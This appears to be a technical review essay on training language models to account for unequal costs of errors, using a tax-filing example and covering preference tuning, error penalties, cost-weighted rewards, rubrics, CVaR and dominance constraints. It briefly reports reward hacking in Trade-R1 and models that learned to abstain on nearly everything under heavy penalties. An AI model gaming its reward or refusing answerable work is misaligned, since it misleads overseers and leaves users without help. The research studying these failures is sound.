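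When Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt, the implied ratios usually moved towards them, though some stopped short and others overshot. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, but its ratio moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning. A developer therefore couldn't count on getting a 3% threshold by writing costs of $300 and $9,700 into the prompt.

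Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) later separated the steps further by asking smaller models for both a probability and a decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, they gave 200 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and education to six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a student may drop out. Needless support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is a dropout probability of about 9%.

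When the models replied directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Larger models were barely more consistent. Mentioning payoffs in the prompt also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond normal random variation, although the evidence was the same. RiskEval found no such shift, but it asked larger models about the correctness of their own answers, which may be a different kind of judgement. Where the shift occurs, it undermines the decision threshold, which relies on a probability that doesn't depend on the payoffs.

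The three most capable models, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, were more consistent when they reasoned step by step. Without any extra training, they then contradicted their own probabilities in only 5% to 8% of cases. Yamin and colleagues interpret earlier work as showing that frontier models are also fairly coherent, though imperfect. The step-by-step results suggest that tuned models can make at least some use of unequal costs. But these prompts, unlike ordinary requests for advice, stated both costs and explicitly asked the model to choose between two actions.

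The same models were poor at noticing when a cost was missing. In a second experiment, half of the prompts gave both costs, and the rest replaced one or both with an irrelevant sentence. The models had to say which cost, if any, was missing. When they answered directly, they were right 11% to 43% of the time, although always answering "nothing is missing" would have been right half the time. Step-by-step prompting raised their accuracy to at most 87%, and further training raised it above 90% for most of the models. Without such training, a small model may well recommend an action when the client has given it no way to tell which mistake is worse.

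### Which stage of training is responsible?

These failures can't be attributed to pairwise data alone, because several parts of training encourage them. When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Benchmarks that report only accuracy reward guessing in the same way, and developers choose between models partly by such benchmarks.

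Preference labels can favour answering too, though less strongly. In the earlier example, ten of a hundred clients have to file. If raters who know the outcome prefer correct advice to a referral and a referral to wrong advice, "do not file" beats "ask a specialist" in ninety of the hundred comparisons. The fitted gap is again ln 9 in favour of "do not file", even though that advice costs an average of 970 dollars and a referral costs 100. Under these assumptions, a system that picks the higher score abstains only when its answer is more likely wrong than right. With right-or-wrong rewards, it would never abstain. Given the actual costs, a referral may be the better choice even when the answer is 90% certain.

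Mohamadi and colleagues point out that raters may also mark down an abstention because it doesn't help them. They conclude that neither preference tuning nor right-or-wrong rewards teach a model when not to answer. The models they tested had been through a mixture of training methods, so their results don't show how much each method contributed to the problem. Evidence from reinforcement learning shows that the reward alone can make a model always answer or almost always abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model had solved 70% of the mathematics problems it attempted. When the penalty for an error was about 9, it learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had previously solved every time.

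To find which training stage was responsible, Moon compared versions of four open model families after imitation of example answers, after preference tuning, and at final release. On multiple-choice questions, preference tuning increased overconfidence in all four families. The gap between the probability a model gave its chosen option and its accuracy widened by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy stayed about the same.

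Preference tuning seems to sharpen the model's probabilities uniformly. After Moon rescaled each version's probabilities with a single fitted constant, the versions before and after tuning were about equally well calibrated. Uncorrected sharpening can still do harm. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.8 turns a 10% chance that a client has to file into 1.9%, which is below the 3% threshold, so the advice changes from "file" to "do not file".

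In Moon's test, models made better decisions after preference tuning despite their overconfidence. Utility under the stated scoring rule improved from the imitation stage to the preference stage in all four families. Other work suggests that preference tuning does not simply ruin a model's ability to estimate its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues, as cited by Wang and colleagues, found that the confidence such models put into words is often better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

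At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below a policy of always abstaining, including the four that had only imitated example answers. Those four therefore used the stated threshold poorly before any preference tuning of their own. Preference data could still have influenced them indirectly, because developers often take example answers from other models that have already had preference tuning.

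Moon's comparison is limited to four small families. Two of them share nearly the same training recipe, and the preference data for all four come from only two lineages. The versions also differ in more than the type of data, because each developer followed its own training sequence. None of the 12 is a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. A base model would be the natural starting point, but it may not follow a scoring rule in a prompt reliably enough for a fair test.

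## Do rewards weighted by cost fix the problem?

Cost weights can correct the advice in the filing example. Among the hundred clients in the cost-swap derivation, "do not file" wins ninety comparisons and "file" wins ten. Suppose we weight each comparison in proportion to what the losing answer would have cost the client. When "file" wins, the losing answer would have meant a missed filing, so the comparison gets a weight of 9,700. When "do not file" wins, the weight is 300.

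Let h be the reward gap in favour of "file". The average weighted loss is

L(h) = −0.1 × 9,700 × log σ(h) − 0.9 × 300 × log σ(−h)
= −970 log σ(h) − 270 log σ(−h).

The slope is 1,240 × σ(h) − 970, which is zero where σ(h) = 970 / 1,240, or about 78%. The fitted gap is therefore

h = ln(970 / 270) = 1.28.

Without weights, the same comparisons gave a gap of 2.2 in favour of "do not file". With them, the gap favours "file", which is the cheaper advice. For any probability p that the law requires filing,

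h = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(c_FN / c_FP).

The weights add the logarithm of the cost ratio, here about 3.5, to the gap, so it changes sign exactly at the 3% decision threshold. Swapping the two costs gives a gap of 5.7 in favour of "do not file", so the two cost tables no longer produce the same model.

Multiplying both weights by the same number scales the whole loss without moving its minimum. A developer who considers tax comparisons important and counts each one a thousand times still gets a gap of 2.2 in favour of "do not file". The extra weight shifts the fit toward tax questions over spelling questions when the reward model can't fit both well, but it adds no information about which mistake on a tax question is worse.

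For the same reason, the weighted gap contains no absolute amounts, and costs of 97 and 3 dollars also give 1.28. The squared-error loss that Whitfill and Slocum use for stated payments would keep the amounts. If the raters state the client's actual loss in each case, the average loss is

0.1 × (h − 9,700)² + 0.9 × (h + 300)²,

which is lowest at the mean, 970 − 270 = 700 dollars. That is the full difference in expected cost between the two pieces of advice.

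Even with the right reward gap, the KL penalty leaves the client only partly protected. If β = 1 and the starting model is evenly split, the tuned model advises "file" 78% of the time, at an average cost of 422 dollars. The average would be 900 dollars with unweighted comparisons and 270 dollars if the model always advised "file". Recovering the 10% chance that a client has to file from the weighted gap also requires subtracting the 3.5 first.

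### Penalties for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, developers can set the reward for each outcome directly, so they don't need comparisons. The simplest version uses the scoring rule from the abstention tests as the training reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error. An answer that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above λ / (1 + λ), the same threshold as before.

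Mohamadi and colleagues found that models mostly ignore a penalty stated in the prompt. They then trained small models on this reward, one for each value of λ. The first task was a logic puzzle about an island where every inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty (λ = 0), the model answered everything and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones.

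They repeated the experiment with the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and with medical exam questions:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | MATH: wrong | MATH: abstained | MATH: right when answering | Medical: abstained | Medical: right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
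| 2 | 67% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 99.6% | too few answers |

This is good evidence that training can make a model act on the penalty for an error. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 had changed the medical model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. The trained models also tended to abstain on harder problems. On the MATH problems that the λ = 1 model declined, the model trained without a penalty was right 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On those that the λ = 10 model declined, it was right 75% of the time, so the most cautious model gave up many problems that it could probably have solved. Abstaining on those problems as a group was still the better policy, because 75% is well below the 91% accuracy required to justify answering.

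Higher penalties can also produce a model that never answers. On the medical questions, near-total abstention at λ = 10 may be sensible, since no version of the model was right more than 87% of the time when it answered. On the puzzles, total abstention was a training failure. The model trained at λ = 20 never answered and so scored 0, while the model trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with the same penalty of 20 points per error.

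The training method makes such a collapse hard to reverse. It samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers abstain, they all score 0, and the scores don't change the model. *When2Speak* (2026) describes a similar problem in training an assistant to judge when to join a group conversation. When batches were drawn at random, the model went silent immediately and stayed silent.

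No model in these experiments was trained with a penalty close to the one in the filing example. If a right answer is worth 100 dollars to the client and a wrong one costs 9,700, then λ = 97, and the model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. The most cautious MATH model was right 95.8% of the time when it answered. At λ = 97 it would lose about 2 points per question, or 204 dollars, and the client would do better with a model that always abstained. Accuracy above 99% is possible on narrow tasks, since the λ = 10 model achieved it on the puzzles it answered.

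Other work on this reward uses even lower values of λ. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a study by Jha and colleagues that fixes the penalty for an error at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining, which is the same decision in different units. The rewards in that study correspond to values of λ between 0.03 and 1.86. For λ to reach 97, the reward for abstaining would have to be 98% of the reward for a correct answer.

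A single λ sets the penalty for a wrong answer relative to no answer, but it also treats all errors alike. In the filing example, with correct advice worth 100 dollars, λ should be 97 for a missed filing and 3 for a needless one. If a developer uses 3 for both and there is a 10% chance that the client has to file, "do not file" is right 90% of the time. That is above the 75% threshold, so the model gives that advice, which costs 970 dollars on average. With 97 for both, the model wouldn't advise "file" until it was 99% sure that the law required it.

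### A separate price for each mistake

Developers can account for the direction of the error by setting each reward to the negative of the corresponding cost in the cost table. In the filing example, the reward is −300 for a needless filing, −9,700 for a missed filing, −100 for a referral to the specialist, and 0 for correct advice. A model that maximises its average reward then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

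A common training step can erase the monetary amounts from the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out, multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the result.

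Ignoring the specialist, suppose that four of eight sampled answers advise "file" and the other four "do not file". For a client who has to file, the rewards are 0 and −9,700; for one who doesn't, they are −300 and 0. After the division, the better answers get +1 and the worse ones −1 in both cases. Each of the ten clients who have to file therefore pushes the model towards "file" exactly as hard as each of the other ninety pushes it towards "do not file", and the model learns "do not file", as it did from unweighted comparisons. Without the division, each of the ten pushes with a strength of 4,850 and each of the ninety with 150. The totals are then 48,500 for "file" and 13,500 for "do not file", so the model learns "file".

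Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, derive the same cancellation for any group with two reward levels and drop the division for that reason. They work at Microsoft on the system that decides whether to show an advertisement during a conversation with the company's Copilot assistant. An unwanted advertisement may damage a user's trust, so they penalise it more than a missed opportunity:

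| | Show an advertisement | Show none |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement is suitable | 1 | −1 |
| An advertisement is unsuitable | −2 | 1 |

One error's penalty is twice the other's, but the model's incentive to avoid it is only 1.5 times as strong, because each mistake also forfeits the reward of 1 for being right. The two errors therefore lower its score by 3 points and 2 points, and the model should show an advertisement when the chance that it is suitable exceeds 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%. With a ratio of 2, the threshold would be 67%. *SA-DRL* (2026), which trains a ransomware detector, gives a missed attack −2 and a false alarm −0.5, a ratio of four to one, but calculates that the effective ratio is only about two to one. If a developer wanted the ratio of 32 in the filing example, with 1 point for correct advice and −1 for a needless filing, a missed filing would need a reward of about −64.

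Zuo and colleagues first trained their model to imitate reasoned judgements on 24,000 conversations, then applied the cost-weighted rewards to another 3,000. After the imitation stage, the model's rate of unwanted advertisements was 75% lower than a prompted GPT-5's, but its rate of suitable ones was also 17% lower. After the second stage, its rate of suitable advertisements matched GPT-5's and its rate of unwanted ones was 39% lower. The final model therefore showed more advertisements of both kinds than the version trained by imitation alone, even though the reward penalised unwanted ones more heavily. The second stage seems to have moved an overcautious model back to a better balance. Zuo and colleagues don't report a run with equal penalties, so it's unclear how much the unequal ones contributed.

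*CRS-Triage* (2026) does include that comparison, for a system that assigns urgency levels to emergency patients. Equal penalties slightly improved the system's overall classification score but increased the share of patients whose urgency it underestimated. Raising the penalty on this error consistently reduced it, but the system then overestimated the urgency of more patients. The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, though the triage system is a specialised classifier, not a chatbot giving advice.

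None of these three projects measured the costs behind its ratio. *CRS-Triage* uses three to one because that gave a good balance of results. *SA-DRL* presents its four-to-one ratio as correct in direction, not as an estimate, and keeps the numbers small partly because large rewards might destabilise learning. Zuo and colleagues chose the values in their table by hand. If the true ratio is 32, a hand-picked ratio of three is better than treating the errors as equal, but it puts the threshold at 25% instead of 3%, so a client with a 10% chance of having to file would still get the wrong advice.

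### Severity scales and rubrics

Machine translation has the longest-established severity weights. Professional translators mark each error in a text and grade its severity, and each grade carries a number of points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), which uses such annotations to train translation models, lists 25 points for a passage too garbled to count as a translation, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for minor punctuation. The worst error counts 250 times as much as the mildest, a far wider range than any of the hand-set penalties above.

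However, the points describe the text, not the consequences for someone who relies on it. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which set out this version of the weights, left out the "critical" grade that many similar schemes include because its definition often depends on context. This is reasonable for comparing translation systems. But it also removes the cases where severity comes closest to cost, since an annotator who doesn't know what the text is for may consider a wrong digit in a dosage no worse than one in a restaurant review.

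In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave each word a reward based on error severity, using an automatic system to find and grade the errors. The standard scale gives 0 to a correct word, −1 to a minor error, −5 to a major one and −25 to a critical one. They got better translations with a much gentler scale of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the same four categories. They measured general translation quality, so the comparison doesn't show which scale left fewer critical errors.

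In medicine, developers use rubrics, which list what an answer should or should not do and assign points to each item. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health prompts with rubrics from experts, includes negative points for undesirable behaviour. It began as a test, but *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the prompts for training and the other 1,000 for evaluation.

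Rubrics can express an asymmetry within one prompt, which an ordinary preference label can't, but the points may not follow the costs. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it fails to recommend professional help for symptoms such as numbness or weakness. On these criteria, an answer with the texting tip but no warning about these symptoms scores one point more than an answer with the warning but no tip. Numbness or weakness may be signs of nerve damage, so a patient would surely prefer the answer with the warning.

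The scoring formula then removes some of the information in the points. HealthBench adds up the points that an answer earns and loses, then divides the sum by the positive points available for that prompt. If the positive criteria add up to 15, omitting the warning lowers the score by 0.33. If they add up to 100, the same omission lowers it by 0.05. A serious failing can therefore count for less because the experts listed more desirable things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits an answer for avoiding each undesirable behaviour and divides by the positive and negative points together. This changes the scale, but each prompt's score is still divided by that prompt's own total.

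A judge, usually another language model in training, must also decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that such judges give high marks on criteria even when the required information or action is missing from the answer. A heavy penalty for omitting a warning has no effect if the judge marks the missing warning as present.

### Money as the reward

When an outcome has a monetary value, developers can use that amount as the reward. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) trains a simulated lender that earns the interest if a borrower repays, loses the loan if the borrower defaults, and gets 0 if it refuses. This is the three-level reward with λ set by the terms of the loan. At 10% interest, a default costs ten times what a repayment earns, so λ = 10 and the lender should approve only applicants who are more than 91% likely to repay. The lender isn't given that probability,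 so it has to learn from outcomes, which it sees only for the loans it approves.

This approach doesn't require anyone to invent a ratio, but a single outcome is a very noisy guide to a decision. Among ten clients who each have a 10% chance of having to file, there is a 35% chance that none of them does. If none does, not filing appears to cost nothing and filing appears to waste $3,000. The average reward converges on the expected cost only over many cases, and rarer losses require more cases.

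Financial markets are an extreme case, since prices move for many reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on market returns degenerated into reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward without making better decisions. They filtered the returns by checking whether the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed. This reduced the problem, but the reward then no longer depended only on money.

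*Trading-R1* (2025) bases rewards for its model's decisions on labels derived from market returns. It takes a share's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, divides them by recent volatility, combines them, and sorts the results into five labels from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Dividing by volatility makes calm and turbulent periods comparable, but a 2% loss on a steady share can then count as much as a 10% loss on a volatile one, which costs an investor five times as much.

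In a simulation over three months of 2024, the trained model had the highest return of any model tested on three of six assets, including 8.1% on Nvidia shares. Three months is a short period, and the model's training data came from a rising market for large-company shares. *Trading-R1* warns that its mixture of rewards can make training unstable and advises against using the model for high-stakes decisions.

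Some work reports profits without training on money. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models to forecast events from questions whose answers were already known. After training, the researchers simulated bets with the forecasts and made 52 dollars, a return of 10%. The models supplied probabilities, and errors had monetary costs only in the bets.

### A right answer and a cost for every case

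All these methods need information that a preference label doesn't contain. A developer has to know which answer was right to weight a comparison or set a penalty, and also has to know what each error would have cost to price the errors separately. Mohamadi and colleagues could check every answer exactly, and they leave tasks without exact answers to future work. For some tax questions, a developer could know both the right answer and the cost of an error, because a program can apply the filing rules to a client whose circumstances are fully specified, and the law sets the penalties. Questions about whether to buy an insurance policy or wait another month before seeing a doctor are much harder to check, and the cost of a mistake may not be known for years.

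Costs also differ from client to client. If the penalty for not filing is 500 dollars instead of 10,000, a missed filing costs only 200 dollars more than correct advice. If there is a 10% chance that the client must file, "do not file" then has an expected cost of 20 dollars, against 270 for "file". A model trained on the original cost table would give this client the wrong advice. Training a separate model for every cost table is impractical, so a single model would have to adjust its advice to the amounts in the prompt.

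Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on MATH by training one model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, drawn at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained only with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better. A model that ignores the stated penalty has the same expected reward as if every error carried a penalty of 3.6, so training can settle on a policy for the average penalty and gain little from using the stated one.

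## Do objectives that guard against the worst outcomes supply the missing amounts?

Cost-weighted rewards need a price for every mistake, but several other methods don't, and instead try to improve a model's worst results. Such a method could protect a client from a 9,700-dollar error without anyone entering that figure if the most expensive mistakes also had the lowest scores. But the scores usually come from comparisons or safety labels, neither of which includes a dollar amount.

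### Four ways to limit bad results

These methods are easiest to understand when costs are in dollars. An expected-cost constraint puts a limit, τ, on the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

If the average cost is limited to 300 dollars per client and each client has a 10% chance of having to file, a model that always advises "file" meets the limit, with an average cost of 270 dollars. A model that always advises "do not file" exceeds it, with an average cost of 970 dollars.

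The other three methods depend on how costs are spread across cases. Line the cases up from cheapest to most expensive, and let Q(q) be the cost of the case a fraction q of the way along. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of cases, α:

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ Q(q) dq, with q running from 1 − α to 1.

A spectral risk measure averages over all the cases but can give the expensive ones more weight:

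ρ = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

The weight w(q) is never negative, never falls as q rises, and averages 1. A constant weight gives the ordinary average. A weight of 1/α on the worst cases and 0 on the rest gives CVaR. For a client with a 10% chance of having to file, the measures come to:

| | "File" | "Do not file" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 270 dollars | 970 dollars |
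| Spectral measure with w(q) = 2q | 297 dollars | 1,843 dollars |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 300 dollars | 4,850 dollars |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 300 dollars | 9,700 dollars |

First-order stochastic dominance compares two sets of costs without averaging them. Option A has lower costs than option B in this sense if

Q_A(q) ≤ Q_B(q) for every q.

In other words, for any amount, A is no more likely than B to cost more than that. Neither piece of advice in the table passes this test. Halfway along the line, "do not file" costs nothing and "file" costs 300 dollars, but at the expensive end "do not file" costs 9,700 dollars. If the two error costs were swapped, "do not file" would cost no more than "file" at any point, so dominance would be enough to choose it.

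### A limit on the average cost score

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the expected-cost constraint into language-model tuning. Their raters compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and also marked each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the other labels trained a cost model, which gives each answer a cost score C. For each pair, the cost model's loss is

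−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so all prompts share a zero point, which comparisons within a prompt can't provide.

Ideally, every possible answer would have a cost score below zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead. Training maximises the average reward minus λ times the average cost score, and raises λ whenever the average cost score is above the limit. Nine answers that score −1 can therefore offset one that scores +9. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps both the average limit and the Bradley-Terry assumption for costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*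 (2026) describes another successor, HC-RLHF, which requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit.

The 2023 method worked well on the harms it targeted. Three rounds of tuning a seven-billion-parameter model cut the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The adjustable λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried.

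However, the cost score does not depend on the dollar amounts in the cost table. In the cost-swap derivation, the wrong advice is "file" for ninety clients and "do not file" for ten. Raters would mark the wrong advice unsafe and the right advice safe, and rank the wrong advice as more harmful. Minimising the loss gives "file" a cost score of about 1.6 and "do not file" a score of about −1.6. With the limit at zero, the model can advise "file" to at most half of these clients, whether a missed filing costs 9,700 dollars or 300.

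Raters might not mark the mistake as unsafe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 categories of harm, including economic crime, privacy violation and physical harm, but none covers a polite, mistaken answer about a tax form.

Their dataset does include a severity level for each unsafe answer. Minor harm is brief and needs no outside help, moderate harm may be serious for individuals, and severe harm is widespread and long-lasting. Because raters grade each answer separately, these levels are comparable across prompts. But the cost model's loss uses only the safe or unsafe label. The levels were used in a separate filter, which correctly classified 64% of the severe cases.

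Ji and colleagues also compared cost scores with people's safety grades and found that answers with worse grades had higher cost scores on average. The score crossed zero close to the line people drew between safe and unsafe. The scores can therefore roughly rank harms across prompts, even though the training data don't record how bad each harm is.

### Training on the worst answers

A limit on the average can still allow rare disasters, so some researchers train on the worst results. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of answers and rank them by score. They first train the model on the whole batch, then gradually narrow training to the lowest-scoring answers, because a model trained only on failures early on has no good answers to learn from.

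The models continued film reviews and online comments, and automatic classifiers scored the results for positive sentiment or lack of toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the risk-averse GPT-2 averaged a sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF. These averages varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37, respectively. Results on toxic openings also improved. The tests averaged scores over the hardest prompts rather than the worst answers, so they don't measure CVaR directly, but they suggest that the method helps where ordinary tuning does worst.

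Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, make α adjustable after training. Their model receives α along with the prompt, and a small network uses it to mix five sets of extra parameters. For training they write CVaR, now for rewards instead of costs, as

CVaR = max over η of [η − (1/α) × average shortfall below η].

The best η is the score that separates the worst fraction α from the rest, and a second network learns to predict it. The researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model at five values of α and tested it at four others. In the safety task, the score is the negative of a cost model's output, so higher is better:

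| Training | Average score of worst 20% | Average score of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| For the worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| For the worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |

One adjustable model, with about 1% more parameters, did almost as well as a set of specialised models. Prompting an untrained model to be more careful gave only 0.98 on the worst 20%. Liu and colleagues caution that their scores are imperfect proxies for human judgement, though a separate language-model judge gave broadly similar results.

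The two methods define the worst answers differently. Chaudhary and colleagues pool answers to different prompts, which works because their classifiers score every text on the same scale. An ordinary reward model has no common scale across prompts, so adding 10 to all its scores on spelling prompts could remove every spelling answer from the worst group. Liu and colleagues find the worst answers to each prompt separately and then average across prompts, so adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt does no harm. But the worst answers about spelling then count as much as the worst answers about tax, unless the reward gaps on tax are larger.

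In both methods, the worst cases are also answers the model might write rather than things that might happen to the client. The comparisons in the cost-swap derivation put "do not file" 2.2 points above "file". If a model gives each answer half the time, the worst 10% of its answers are all "file". The average score of that 10% rises only if the model advises "file" less than 10% of the time, and it is highest when the model never does, so guarding against the worst answers here makes the expensive advice, "do not file", more common.

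If the reward were instead each client's actual loss in dollars, the worst 10% would contain the missed filings, and CVaR training would push the model towards "file". CVaR training can therefore make good use of dollar amounts, but someone has to supply them.

### Equal scores, unequal losses

Suppose two policies, meaning two ways a tuned model might answer, each make 2 errors in 100 answers. Policy A's errors cost 50 dollars each, while one of policy B's costs 50 dollars and the other costs 50,000 dollars. The reward model scores every error at −4 and every correct answer at 2.

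| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 answers | 2 | 2 |
| Average score, worst 2% | −4 | −4 |
| Average cost, worst 2% | 50 dollars | 25,025 dollars |
| Average cost, all answers | 1 dollar | 500.50 dollars |

Choosing a smaller α doesn't help, because the worst 1% also scores −4 under both policies. The two policies have the same distribution of scores, so other spectral measures and dominance can't distinguish them either.

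Scores that differ for reasons other than cost can do more damage. Because reward gaps are in units of rater noise, a 50-dollar error that everyone notices may score −6, and a 50,000-dollar error that few people notice may score −1. CVaR would then favour a policy that makes two 50,000-dollar errors over one that makes two 50-dollar errors.

Focusing on the worst cases also magnifies mistakes in the scores. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a corrupted comparison can change which cases belong to the worst group, and that CVaR can multiply the weight of such cases by up to 1/α, which is 50 at α = 2%. If raters miss the 50,000-dollar error and the reward model gives it a good score, the error drops out of the worst group and the extra weight goes to other cases.

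### When the order of severity is enough

Stochastic dominance does not need the amounts if the scores rank all outcomes correctly by cost, even when the gaps between scores mean nothing. The true cost is then some increasing function h of the score. If Q_A(q) ≤ Q_B(q) for every q, then h(Q_A(q)) ≤ h(Q_B(q)) for every q, so a dominance comparison made in scores also holds in dollars.

If the reward model scored the 50,000-dollar error at −4.1 instead of −4, policy A would be at least as good as policy B at every point and better at one. That difference of 0.1 would be enough to establish that A costs less, whatever the dollar amounts are.

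Averages don't have this property. Suppose policy C makes two errors that cost 3,000 dollars each, and the cost score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss, which keeps every error in the right order. Policy C's errors score 3.5 each, and policy B's score 1.7 and 4.7. The worst-2% average is 3.5 for C and 3.2 for B, so B looks safer. In dollars, the same averages are 3,000 for C and 25,025 for B. A dominance test avoids this mistake because it ranks neither policy above the other, since B's smaller error costs less than either of C's and its larger error costs more.

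*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) describes the same problem in happiness research. Surveys ask people to choose among ordered categories, and researchers then compare the average happiness of groups. With large samples, the estimated distributions almost always cross, so some increasing rescaling reverses the ranking. For instance, the conclusion about whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether researchers assume a normal or a log-normal distribution. Comparisons of tuned models may well have the same difficulty, since a new version that prevents many small errors can introduce a rare large one.

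The order also has to hold across prompts, because each policy's hundred answers come from a hundred different conversations. Comparisons within a prompt don't supply an order across prompts. Severity grades like those Ji and colleagues collected would supply part of it, but with only three levels, a $50,000 loss and a $5 million loss could get the same grade. Two policies that differ only in those losses would again look identical.

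### What remains of dominance in training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use dominance to tune a three-billion-parameter model. Strict dominance is difficult to optimise, so they measure how far the tuned model improves on a reference model, which in their case is the model before reinforcement learning:

improvement = ∫ max(0, Q_reference(q) − Q_tuned(q)) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

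Training must bring this quantity to at least κ, which is set at 10. It again maximises reward with an adjustable weight λ on the constraint. Other versions of the method add weights w(q) inside the integral to emphasise the high-cost end.

The formula counts only the parts of the line where costs fall. Suppose the tuned model's cost score is 12 points lower over the cheapest nine-tenths of the line and 200 points higher over the most expensive tenth. The improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets the target, even though the average cost score has risen by 9.2 points. Chittepu and colleagues prove that meeting the target lowers the matching average or spectral measure by at least κ, provided that costs rise nowhere on the line. They state that such increases typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint itself doesn't prevent them.

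The target is also in score units. If every cost score is multiplied by ten, a target of 10 becomes equivalent to a target of 1 on the original scale, although the order of the answers is the same. The constraint therefore no longer depends only on that order, which was the property that made dominance attractive.

Apart from smoothing that the researchers add for numerical reasons, the model update gives each sampled answer a bonus of λ times the share of points on the line that have improved and whose cost is at least as high as the answer's own. This share depends only on how the answer's cost ranks, so an increasing rescaling of the costs leaves it unchanged. The rescaling can still change λ, and with it the balance between safety and helpfulness, because λ responds to the gap between the improvement and κ.

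Ranks would be enough to get the order right if they were correct, but the published method calculates them from a pool of answers to different prompts. Chittepu and colleagues say they train the cost model with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which gives no common scale for such a pool. They also say they follow the procedure of Dai and colleagues, whose safe or unsafe labels would add a shared zero point but no direct information about which unsafe answers are worse.

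The results are encouraging for general safety, but less encouraging for the worst cases than the theory might suggest. In the table, the cost model determines which answers count as safe. For the last two columns, GPT-4o mini compared each version with the average-limit method on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and could call a tie.

| Version | Safe answers | Wins against average limit | Losses |
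|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| Dominance, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Dominance, weight on the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Dominance, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

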